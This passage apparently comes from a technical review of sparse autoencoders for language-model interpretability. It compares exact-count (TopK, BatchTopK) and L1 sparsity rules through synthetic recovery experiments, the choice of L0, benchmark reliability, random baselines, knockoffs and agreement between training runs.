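Training length is harder to rule out. Choi and colleagues trained every method for five passes, or about 39,000 updates, at the same learning rate, to make it less likely that undertraining caused the failures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 200 million activations and about 195,000 updates, although their data was also more complex. L1's negative explained variance at $\beta = 1$ suggests that the shorter schedule was not enough for at least some models. Longer training or a different learning rate could therefore change some rankings.

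None of the four studies isolates the effect of the sparsity rule in a method that otherwise works well. Researchers could do this with ConSDL by replacing its lasso step with a solver that repeatedly selects $k$ atoms and refits them, such as iterative hard thresholding, while keeping the dictionary updates, similarity penalty and amount of training the same. Any difference in recovery would then come much more directly from the choice between an exact count and an L1 penalty.

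## Experiments in which the count is set too low or too high

Comparing two methods at the same L0 is fairer, but that L0 may not suit the data. The $k = 1$ case of the three-atom example showed that too low a count can lead to choosing a wrong atom even from a correct dictionary. If the count is too low during training, the atoms also change to make up for the missing coefficients. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this effect in small models with planted features and then looked for signs of it in language models.

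### Five features and a count of 1.8

Their smallest model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so inputs have two active features on average, a number they call the true L0. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four, and there are no other correlations. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders because BatchTopK allows a fractional average count.

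With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions. With L0 set to 1.8, the atoms for features 1 to 4 each gained a component along feature 0, but none along one another. This autoencoder started from the correct dictionary, so a bad starting point can't explain the error. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the four atoms gained a negative component along feature 0. When the features were uncorrelated, the atoms didn't mix. The mixing grew as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7, and below that the atoms hardly resembled the features.

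The errors in these experiments come from learning the dictionary. The true atoms don't overlap here, whereas overlap between them causes most of the selection errors in the regression theorems. The dictionary errors could also make latents hard to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter", only because the two rarely occur together.

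They then repeated the test with 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every atom mixed several features, and the atoms for common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, some atoms were mixtures, but many were still correct.

### Why the wrong dictionary reconstructs better

At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the true atoms had an error of 4.88. Training minimises this error, so it favours the wrong dictionary. The gap appears even when the count is only slightly too low. In *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a blog post about a model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, the wrong dictionary had an error of 0.42 at $k = 4$ and the right one had an error of 0.53.

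When the count is too low, the autoencoder has to drop some active features. An atom that is active at the same time can make up for part of a dropped feature by tilting toward it. The tilt causes an error whenever the dropped feature is absent. That error grows with the square of the tilt, while the benefit grows in proportion to the tilt, so a small enough tilt lowers the total error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two versions of this, both assuming perpendicular features and an autoencoder with no biases whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. In Theorem F.1, two features sometimes occur together, but the autoencoder can use only one latent per input. The dictionary with the lowest error then contains a mixed atom. In their example, the first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with the second on another 40%. The true atoms give an average error of 0.4, and tilting the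 first atom toward the second lowers it to 0.154. Feature absorption, as in the earlier example, lowers it to zero.

Theorem F.2 shows that, for any number of features and any $k$, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more than $k$ active features. Gradient-based training will therefore move away from the true dictionary even if it starts there.

The theorems don't fully match the experiments. In the proof of F.2, atoms always tilt toward a dropped feature, because feature strengths are positive. In the experiments, atoms didn't tilt when there was no correlation, and they tilted away from the feature when the correlation was negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the direction reverses for negatively correlated features, but this doesn't follow from their formula. The decoder's bias, which the theorem leaves out, probably explains the difference.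 A bias can supply the average amount of what the autoencoder drops, so an atom only needs to correct for inputs where the dropped feature is more or less likely than usual.

Theorem F.2 also doesn't give the size of the tilt. In a rough calculation for equally strong features, the atom for feature $i$ tilts toward feature $j$ by at most about the share of $i$'s inputs on which $j$ is active but dropped. This share is tiny for rare, independent features but can be large for features that often occur together.

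### Comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity

Researchers often compare sparse autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and favoring the method with the lower error at each L0. Below the true L0, a perfect dictionary would rank behind a wrong one. A lower error there could mean that a method finds better features or that it mixes features more effectively.

When L0 is too low, worse atoms can give better reconstruction, which weakens some of the evidence for exact counts. Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, and they didn't directly assess whether people could interpret the latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for this layer is about 200 to 250. If so, all three values were too low. Gao and colleagues preferred TopK over L1 because it reconstructed better, and the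 same concern applies to the extent that their L0 values were also too low.

### Counts that are too high

Setting the count too high causes errors that are less systematic. With spare latents, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, and training may settle on any of them. In the 20-feature model, an L0 of 6 slightly damaged some atoms, and an L0 of 8 ruined most of the dictionary's atoms. The damage affected rare features first, whereas too low a count damaged common features first.

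In Bal's test, where the true L0 was about 1, recovery fell as the codes became denser, with an L1 penalty as well as with TopK.

Starting with too high a count does less lasting harm than starting too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two autoencoders on the 50-feature data, starting at L0s of 20 and 2. They gradually moved both L0s to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then trained for 5,000 more. The autoencoder that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that training with too low a count leads to a local minimum that is hard to escape, because specific mixtures of features reduce the error. Longer training at the correct L0 might have corrected more of the atoms.

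Starting with a dense code and making it sparser therefore seems safer, as Makhzani and Frey did for a different reason. L1 autoencoders often do this by default. On their benchmark SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the L1 penalty gradually over the first third of training. A TopK autoencoder with a constant $k$ has no such gradual increase in sparsity, so some differences between the two may come from the training schedule rather than the sparsity rule.

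### Estimating the right count

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the similarity between atoms. If many atoms contain a bit of the same feature, they will resemble one another. For a dictionary of $m$ atoms $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the measure is the average absolute cosine over all pairs:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|.$$

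In the 50-feature model, this was lowest at the true L0. They then trained autoencoders at many L0 values on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b:

| Model and layer | Autoencoder | Similarity between atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1b, layer 7 | BatchTopK | Clear minimum, with a sharp rise below about 200 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 5 | BatchTopK | Sharp rise below about 200, nearly flat for a long stretch above |
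| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Minimum around 200 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | JumpReLU | Minimum around 250 to 300 |

The point just before the sharp rise, called the elbow, was also roughly where simple classifiers using a few latents were best at detecting known concepts. Most of the publicly available autoencoders checked had an L0 below 100. If the true L0 is near 200, it also exceeds the roughly 110 active atoms that the lasso can recover, according to Wainwright's formula, in a random dictionary of similar size.

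Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge several limits. Some curves are almost flat over a wide range, so $c_{dec}$ is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the best one. Its agreement with the classifiers is imperfect, especially at high L0. They tested only a few layers, assumed that features are linear, and didn't evaluate TopK separately. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise $c_{dec}$, which worked well in small models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

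A low $c_{dec}$ doesn't show that the atoms are right, either. Random atoms in 2,304 dimensions would score only about 0.017. If related concepts have similar directions, the correct dictionary may not have the lowest score.

The classifier results are weaker support than they seem, because a classifier can learn its own threshold for a latent that is active too often. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, where an average input has 34 active features. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, the match between atoms and planted features improved slightly or levelled off, but the latents' F1 scores fell steadily in four of the five designs. So in more realistic data, the best L0 for learning atoms can differ from the best L0 for detecting features.

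The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the best L0 was near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. So no single L0 is correct for every autoencoder trained on a given language model.

Setting the correct count doesn't always lead to good recovery. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of the four architectures recovered few planted features with L0 set to the true value of 20. The fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all the features in the paper's "constant" setting.

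### Letting the count vary between inputs

A fixed $k$ can match the average number of active features and still be wrong for most inputs. In the equal-frequency data of Choi and colleagues, inputs have 60 active features on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, so a fixed $k$ of 60 is too low for almost half of them. By Theorem F.2, the true dictionary then wouldn't be a local minimum. The effect should be small, though, because only about 5% of active features would exceed the limit and each other feature occurs on about 2% of inputs. Each atom would therefore tilt toward any other feature by only about 0.001. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that BatchTopK did no better than TopK on this data.

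The difference matters more when counts vary widely. Suppose three inputs have 1, 5 and 12 active features, all perpendicular and with a strength of 1, and the dictionary is correct:

| Rule | Setting | Active latents on the three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed $k$ | $k = 6$ | At most 6 on each, so the last input loses 6 features |
| BatchTopK | Average of 6 | 1, 5 and 12 |
| BatchTopK | Average of 5 | 15 in total, so 3 features are lost |
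| Learned thresholds | Any threshold below 1 | 1, 5 and 12 |
| L1 penalty | Any $\lambda$ below 1 | 1, 5 and 12, with every coefficient reduced by $\lambda$ |

BatchTopK adapts the number of active latents to each input, but only if the average number is set correctly. *Priors in Time* (2025) explains how it differs from TopK using a Lagrange multiplier, which acts like a penalty on each active latent. TopK sets a separate penalty for every input, while BatchTopK uses one for the whole batch. In experiments by Bussmann and colleagues, this let BatchTopK use very few latents on the start-of-text token, which carries little information.

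Thresholds and L1 penalties don't need the correct average in this example, because a wide range of settings gives the same counts. Similarly, when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the 50-feature data, L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths. They used a training method from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which presents it as preliminary work. For a coefficient $z_i$ on a unit-length atom, the method's penalty is proportional to $\tanh(c z_i)$. With $c = 4$, the value they used for language models, the tanh is 0.38 for a coefficient of 0.1 and almost exactly 1 for all coefficients above 1. The penalty is therefore nonconvex, similar in shape to SCAD and the MCP.

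This plateau may depend on the data as much as on the method. The planted features are clearly present or absent, whereas a language model may have many weak features, with no obvious gap between the weakest feature and noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't run the same test with an L1 penalty. L1 might find the right count on such data, but its shrinkage can still tilt the atoms, as in the earlier example with two features.

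Giving each latent its own threshold may also help when latents need different cut-offs. In a BatchTopK autoencoder for Gemma-2-2b with an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that the count was too high for some latents and too low for others. BatchTopK uses a single threshold for all latents. Lowering a latent's encoder bias can make its cut-off stricter, but this also reduces its coefficient on every input, much like L1 shrinkage. JumpReLU's separate thresholds avoid this, which may explain why its latents gave better classifiers at high L0.

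Other designs set $k$ separately for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates a text's complexity from the network's activation and gives more complex text a higher $k$. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns the count together with the rest of the autoencoder, which takes more compute. In both, the count rises with complexity, which is plausible but doesn't show that the count matches the number of features the network represents.

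### Choosing the penalty for the lasso

An L1 penalty replaces the choice of $k$ with the choice of $\lambda$. For autoencoders, an automatic controller like the one Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used on SynthSAEBench makes L1 almost as easy as BatchTopK to set to a given average count, but it doesn't help choose that count.

In regression, statisticians usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and measures its prediction error on the rest. Leng, Lin and Wahba proved in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection* (2006) that a lasso tuned for prediction doesn't, in general, reliably select the right variables, even with unlimited data. According to *Leave-one-out cross-validation is risk consistent for lasso* (2012), this failure occurs even when the variables are perpendicular.

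An example shows how large the effect can be. Take 1,000 perpendicular variables, 10 of which have very large true coefficients, and suppose noise adds an error with a variance of 1 to each raw coefficient. The table gives the expected results:

| Method | Right variables | Wrong variables | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, $\lambda = 1.94$ (best for prediction) | 10 | 51 | 61 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 3.72$ | 10 | 0.2 | 148 |
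| Best subset, $k = 10$ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Best subset, $k = 11$ | 10 | 1 | 22 |

Because the lasso shrinks coefficients, it predicts best with a $\lambda$ that selects about five wrong variables for every right one. Best subset selection predicts best at the correct $k$, although this advantage depends on strong signals.

Researchers can't use this advantage in the same way with autoencoders. Cross-validation works because prediction error eventually rises as a model starts to fit noise. An autoencoder reconstructs the same activation its encoder receives, so reconstruction usually keeps improving as L0 rises, even on new text. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't show when to stop adding latents, whether researchers control L0 through $k$ or $\lambda$. As a result, the two fields may tend to make opposite mistakes, with a lasso tuned for prediction keeping too many variables and many published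 autoencoders probably using too few latents.

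## Reconstruction, probing and causal tests on real models

Real models have no planted features to check against, so researchers measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, how closely its latents follow known concepts, and whether changing a latent changes the model's output as expected. The first evidence for exact-count sparsity on real models came from reconstruction.

### How TopK replaced L1

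In June 2024, Gao and colleagues compared TopK with the usual L1 design on activations from GPT-2 Small and GPT-4, and found that TopK had lower reconstruction error at the same L0.

They also put the reconstructions back into the language model and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. TopK's advantage was larger on this test than on squared error, which suggests that it kept more of the information the model uses. But even their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, lost a lot of that information. With its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage with the effect of setting the whole activation to zero, but zeroing harms prediction so much that almost any reconstruction scores well.

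Switching from ReLU with L1 to TopK changes both the training loss and how the encoder selects latents, so the main comparison can't show which change helped. The refitting test showed that shrinkage doesn't fully explain the improvement. Gated autoencoders keep an L1 penalty for detecting features, yet with 32,768 latents they reconstructed about as well as TopK. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't seem to require an exact count, although Gated autoencoders also differ from ReLU ones in other ways.

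Gao and colleagues most clearly separated the effect of the selection rule from that of training by changing the rule after training and leaving the weights alone. For autoencoders trained with L1, keeping a fixed number of latents per input gave nearly the same reconstruction error as keeping every latent above a fixed threshold.

They also found that training with a weak L1 penalty and cutting the code down afterwards sometimes worked better than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same sparsity directly. Wang and colleagues' theorem points to a similar two-step method in regression. At least some of L1's disadvantage therefore comes from using a strong penalty to reach a low L0, and applying a cut-off afterwards instead can avoid that part.

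In this test, TopK's error kept falling when the code could use slightly more latents than the $k$ from training, but rose substantially with many more. Training with two values of $k$ at once fixed this weakness but slightly increased the error at the original $k$.

Gao and colleagues also pointed out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with $k = 1$ by having a latent for every possible direction, though such a dictionary would be useless for interpretation.

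### An L1 hybrid on Pythia and Llama

Chaudhry and colleagues compared TopK with their adaptive elastic net on two language models. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms on Pythia 70M and 131,072 atoms on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives TopK's result first:

| Model | L0 | Explained variance: TopK / elastic net | Dead latents: TopK / elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | About 16 | 0.680 / 0.632 | 2.3% / 6.6% |
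| Pythia 70M | About 32 | 0.760 / 0.719 | 13.9% / 1.3% |
| Pythia 70M | About 128 | 0.904 / 0.854 | 12.0% / 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 32 | 0.505 / 0.199 | 88.0% / 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 64 | 0.580 / 0.400 | 80.2% / 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 128 | 0.656 / 0.469 | 80.3% / 39.3% |

TopK explained more variance in every row. On Llama at an L0 of about 128, it had roughly 26,000 live latents, against 80,000 for the elastic net. But TopK's many dead latents are weak evidence against it as people normally train it, because these runs again had no auxiliary loss. Training was also short, at about 400 million tokens for Llama, compared with 40 billion for Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder.

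Chaudhry and colleagues argue that TopK reconstructs well by relying on a small set of nearly identical latents. Their main evidence is the maximum coherence, which was 1.000 for TopK at every L0 on Llama. This shows that at least two atoms were practically duplicates, but not how many were. The elastic net's maximum was also high, at 0.989, when L0 was about 128.

The 90th percentile of coherence is more informative about the rest of the dictionary, and the order of the two methods reverses between the two models. On Llama at an L0 of about 128, it was 0.438 for TopK and 0.218 for the elastic net. On Pythia at an L0 of about 32, it was 0.329 for TopK and 0.628 for the elastic net. Chaudhry and colleagues count the higher value as better on Pythia and the lower value as better on Llama, so they rate the elastic net as better on both models.

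They also treat an even spread of activity across latents as a sign of a healthy dictionary. On Pythia at an L0 of about 128, the most active tenth of latents accounted for 86% of all activations under TopK and 48% under the elastic net. But some concepts are much more common than others, so activity in a correct dictionary should also be uneven. For example, if the $r$-th most common of 4,096 features occurred with a frequency proportional to $1/r$, capped at 1, and inputs had 128 active features on average, the most common tenth would account for about 64% of activations, which is between the TopK and elastic net results.

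The comparison provides little evidence about the plain L1 penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues report that on Pythia, plain L1 suppressed magnitudes by about 25% at an L0 of about 22 and was very sensitive to its settings, but they give no plain L1 result for Llama. The elastic net is a hybrid, so its results can't be attributed to L1 alone.

### Probing, absorption and causal editing

Probing tests whether a latent follows a known concept. Gao and colleagues used 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and kept the best score. TopK generally did better than ReLU with L1, and both did much better than single entries of the original activation.

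Gao and colleagues also tried to describe each latent with short text patterns, using an algorithm that looked for the shortest phrases that activated the latent and replaced irrelevant words with wildcards. At a similar L0, the patterns for TopK latents covered over 1.5 times as many activations as those for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. They interpret this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. A cut-off might also have removed many weak activations from the L1 codes, but they don't report testing the patterns with one.

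These are the most direct comparisons between L1 and an exact count on known concepts, and TopK does better in both. But neither separates the effects of the penalty, the selection rule and training. They also depend on what people find easy to name or describe, so a real feature with no simple description would score badly.

In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, a suite with tests for probing, feature absorption and causal editing. According to Bal, its results on over 200 autoencoders show that gains on the usual indirect measures don't reliably improve practical performance. Bal also notes that researchers had been unable to remove absorption by changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity. This fits the earlier two-feature example, in which both count and L1 penalties favoured the absorbing dictionary.

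RAVEL, the causal editing test, measures disentanglement, or whether one attribute can change without affecting others. For example, a researcher replaces some of the latent values for a sentence about Paris with values from Tokyo. A good edit changes the language model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

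Later results suggest that how a design controls the number of active latents matters little on these tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each explained 85.2% of the variance on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160. Their probing accuracies were 0.721 and 0.704 when the classifier could use only one latent, and their causal editing scores were 0.720 and 0.722. Neither design uses an L1 penalty, so these results don't compare exact-count sparsity with L1.

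### Random baselines

High scores on these tests are good evidence for a dictionary only if a bad dictionary scores much lower. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this by training autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, the atoms are random and never change. In another, the encoder directions are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. In a third, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

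The table gives averages over three seeds for Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Each cell lists BatchTopK first and JumpReLU second.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 / 0.852 | 0.721 / 0.704 | 0.720 / 0.722 |
| Atoms kept near random | 0.785 / 0.789 | 0.659 / 0.672 | 0.728 / 0.739 |
| Atoms fixed | 0.570 / 0.578 | 0.692 / 0.694 | 0.554 / 0.551 |
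| Encoder directions fixed | 0.475 / 0.609 | 0.638 / 0.635 | 0.641 / 0.623 |

The paper's conclusion that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong, because the paper compares the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline was close on all of them. Across the paper's models and layers, trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The researchers also drew the fixed atoms in the table from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the atoms weren't completely random.

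Atoms kept near their random starting directions can still learn more than that constraint suggests. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it, whereas a typical random atom in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given feature. By the paper's calculation, a constrained atom has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but 0.6 may be enough to do well on many tests. Raising the minimum cosine with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered BatchTopK's causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

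Even so, the baselines show that some scores depend little on the exact atoms. With tens of thousands of latents, some will follow almost any concept by chance, and probing selects the best ones. Language models' descriptions of the latents also scored 0.88 for the near-random version of BatchTopK, close to the 0.90 for the fully trained one.

The baselines also weaken the reconstruction evidence against L1. Autoencoders with atoms kept near random explained about as much variance as a fully trained ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty. One method could therefore reconstruct better than another by as much as the count-based designs outperform L1, yet have worse atoms.

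TopK's success with the paper's planted features didn't carry over to these tests on real models. On Gemma, versions of TopK with random parts performed nearly as well as the trained version.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Small differences between autoencoders' scores may also be noise. In May 2026, Chanin ran tests from SAEBench five times on the same Gemma autoencoder, changing only the random seed of the test. Two single runs must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation of those scores before the difference is unlikely to be due to this noise.

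| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Descriptions by language models | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, success at changing the intended attribute | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

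The probing gap of 0.017 between BatchTopK and JumpReLU is half the threshold for single runs. Averaging three runs lowers the threshold to about 0.02, which is still above the gap. These thresholds leave out differences between training runs, so a reliable comparison needs a gap larger than the thresholds.

Chanin also saved autoencoders at many points during training, since a good measure should improve as an autoencoder learns. Scores on two tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, often got worse during training, and both fell when 500 latents were removed. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most important to one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work. Spurious correlation removal deletes latents linked to a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier for professions. On synthetic data, its score was also negatively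 correlated with true quality when the test removed many latents. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate autoencoders.

The other tests could distinguish very different designs but were less reliable at distinguishing similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures told the variants apart clearly better than chance, and 4 of those measured reconstruction. In one-latent probing on five datasets, a different variant scored best with each seed.

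Reconstruction error is the most stable measure, but it can favour wrong atoms, especially when L0 is too low. Probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable alternative. Chanin's two sets of autoencoders included no L1 models, so the audit shows how to run a better comparison of exact-count sparsity and L1 penalties but does not include that comparison.

### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

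A probing study that checks thousands of latents will find some that seem related to a concept by chance. In November 2025, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each variable a fake copy to compete with. Enkhbayar used 4,096 movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and a published autoencoder for Pythia 70M with 32,768 latents. The procedure had five steps:

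1. **Reduce the list.** Keep the 512 latents with the highest average activation, without using the labels.
2. **Make the copies.** Generate a knockoff of each latent. The copies should have the same correlations as the originals, so that swapping a latent with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The labels play no part in this step.
3. **Let them compete.** Fit one classifier to all 1,024 variables. It is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, so it is itself a form of lasso.
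4. **Score each pair.** Compute $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its knockoff.
5. **Set the cut-off.** Select latents with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest value of $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

The cut-off works because an irrelevant latent should rank below its copy as often as above it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many large positive scores are false discoveries. If the assumptions hold, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected latents is at most $q$.

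With $q = 0.1$, the cut-off was 0.158, and Enkhbayar selected 129 of the 512 latents. By the formula, at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

The null hypothesis for each latent is that it adds no information about the sentiment label once the other latents are known. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a latent is a true feature of the language model. A latent that perfectly detects French would be a null if French had nothing to do with sentiment. Two identical sentiment latents would also both be nulls, since each adds nothing to the other. Some of the remaining 75% of latents may represent other concepts, and others may carry sentiment information that the test missed, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that they "represent noise or spurious correlations" doesn't follow.

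The guarantee is also doubtful because Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the latents had a Gaussian distribution, but sparse codes contain many exact zeros. One of the highest-scoring latents was active on only 5% of sentences, while a Gaussian copy would be nonzero on nearly all of them. Swapping the two would therefore change the joint distribution, which violates the requirement in step 2.

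The experiment covers a single autoencoder, so it doesn't compare sparsity rules. It could be run on an L1 and a TopK autoencoder, but more discoveries wouldn't necessarily mean a better dictionary. With $q = 0.1$, the formula requires at least 10 selected latents, so a dictionary with one perfect sentiment latent and no other useful ones would have no discoveries, while a dictionary that split sentiment between 20 latents could have many.

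### Ablation and steering

Unlike knockoffs, which test association, causal tests change a latent and measure the effect. In the toy network with 22 well-represented features, Bal presented each feature alone on 500 inputs and recorded how often its matched atom fired. Ablation sets that atom's coefficient to zero and compares the drop in the feature's output with the average change in the other outputs. Steering turns the atom on for inputs without the feature and measures how much the feature's output rises.

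In the good TopK autoencoder, with $k = 4$, the median ablation changed the intended output about 169 times as much as the other outputs. In the degraded one, with $k = 13$, the median effect was exactly zero because 17 of its 22 atoms were silent, compared with 2 of 22 in the good autoencoder.

Bal's abstract says the 17 features passed the usual recovery threshold of 0.90, but according to the body of the paper, only one did. The other 16 were already poor matches. When Bal retrained the degraded autoencoder, 18 features passed the threshold, and 3 of them (17%) had atoms that never fired. In the retrained good autoencoder, it was again 2 of 22 (9%). Both failure rates are far below the 77% in the abstract.

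A well-matched atom can stay inactive because the cosine score uses the decoder, while the encoder determines whether the atom activates. In a TopK autoencoder, an atom may point in the right direction but always have an output just below the $k$ largest. Bal found one such atom so close to the cutoff that rounding differences between Windows and Linux changed the result.

The silent atoms in the good autoencoder have a different cause: two opposite features share one atom. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine of −0.9998, and their shared atom fires only for feature 1. Steering still works, since giving the atom a negative coefficient raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as the average of the others.

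Other atoms, probably with slightly smaller cosines, must have represented feature 8 and the second feature with a silent match. If no atom represented a feature whose direction has a length of about 1, that feature alone would add about 0.016 to the reconstruction loss, but the $k = 4$ autoencoders in Bal's original runs had an average loss of only 0.011 for all features together. A score that required the right sign might have found these other atoms.

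The audit doesn't isolate the effect of the sparsity rule either, because both toy autoencoders use TopK. The problem with opposite features should also affect L1 autoencoders with nonnegative codes. Only TopK sets an atom's output to zero because $k$ other outputs are larger, although an L1 autoencoder can similarly keep an atom inactive if its bias is too low.

Bal then applied the audit to a published autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 Small. The model's true directions are unknown, so for each of 83 concepts, Bal wrote eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Only 7 concepts had a matching atom, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and 1 of those 7 atoms never fired for its concept. With so few matches, the 95% confidence interval for that failure rate runs from below 1% to about 58%.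 The causal effects were also weak, and the median ablation changed the intended concept only 1.6 times as much as the others.

One atom was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It may respond to something these subjects share, or the dictionary may lack separate atoms for them. The overlap could also come from the prompts, since eight examples give a rough estimate of a direction and may differ from the other eight in style as well as subject. When Bal added prompts written from a common template, more concepts shared the same atom, which suggests the wording of the prompts causes at least part of the overlap.

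## Agreement between training runs on real models

Another way to test autoencoders on real models is to train the same autoencoder several times with different random seeds and compare the results. Agreement between runs is necessary for recovering a single correct dictionary, but it doesn't prove that the runs have recovered one.

In the synthetic settings of Choi and colleagues, agreement between runs usually correlated closely with recovery (0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes). But in one setting with 9,216 features, matching pursuit runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 with each other and only 0.20 with the planted atoms, so they partly agreed on a dictionary that was mostly wrong.

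This table compares L1 and TopK in the settings with 9,216 features. Each cell gives the average cosine with the planted atoms, then the average cosine between runs:

| Frequencies | L1: recovery / agreement | TopK: recovery / agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ($\beta = 0$) | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.15 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| $\beta = 0.7$ | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.45 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.43 |

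In all four rows, the method with the higher agreement also has the higher recovery, and the same is true with 12,288 features. But the size of the lead can differ a lot between the two measures. At $\beta = 0.7$, TopK leads by 0.15 on recovery but by only 0.03 on agreement, because the L1 runs match one another better than they match the true features. Features in language probably have uneven frequencies too, so a modest L1 lead in agreement on a language model wouldn't show that L1 had recovered more.

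### How many latents two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (January 2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the initial weights differed.

To compare training runs, Paulo and Belrose matched the latents one to one, first by their encoder directions and then by their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents met both conditions, and 30% did in an autoencoder with 131,000 latents for the larger model Llama 3 8B.

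The threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows two atoms to be 45 degrees apart. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs.

Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries and larger values of $k$. On GPT-2, standard ReLU and Gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents between runs than TopK did, even when Paulo and Belrose controlled for sparsity. Gated autoencoders don't shrink the coefficients they keep, so shrinkage in the final codes probably doesn't explain why L1 runs agree more.

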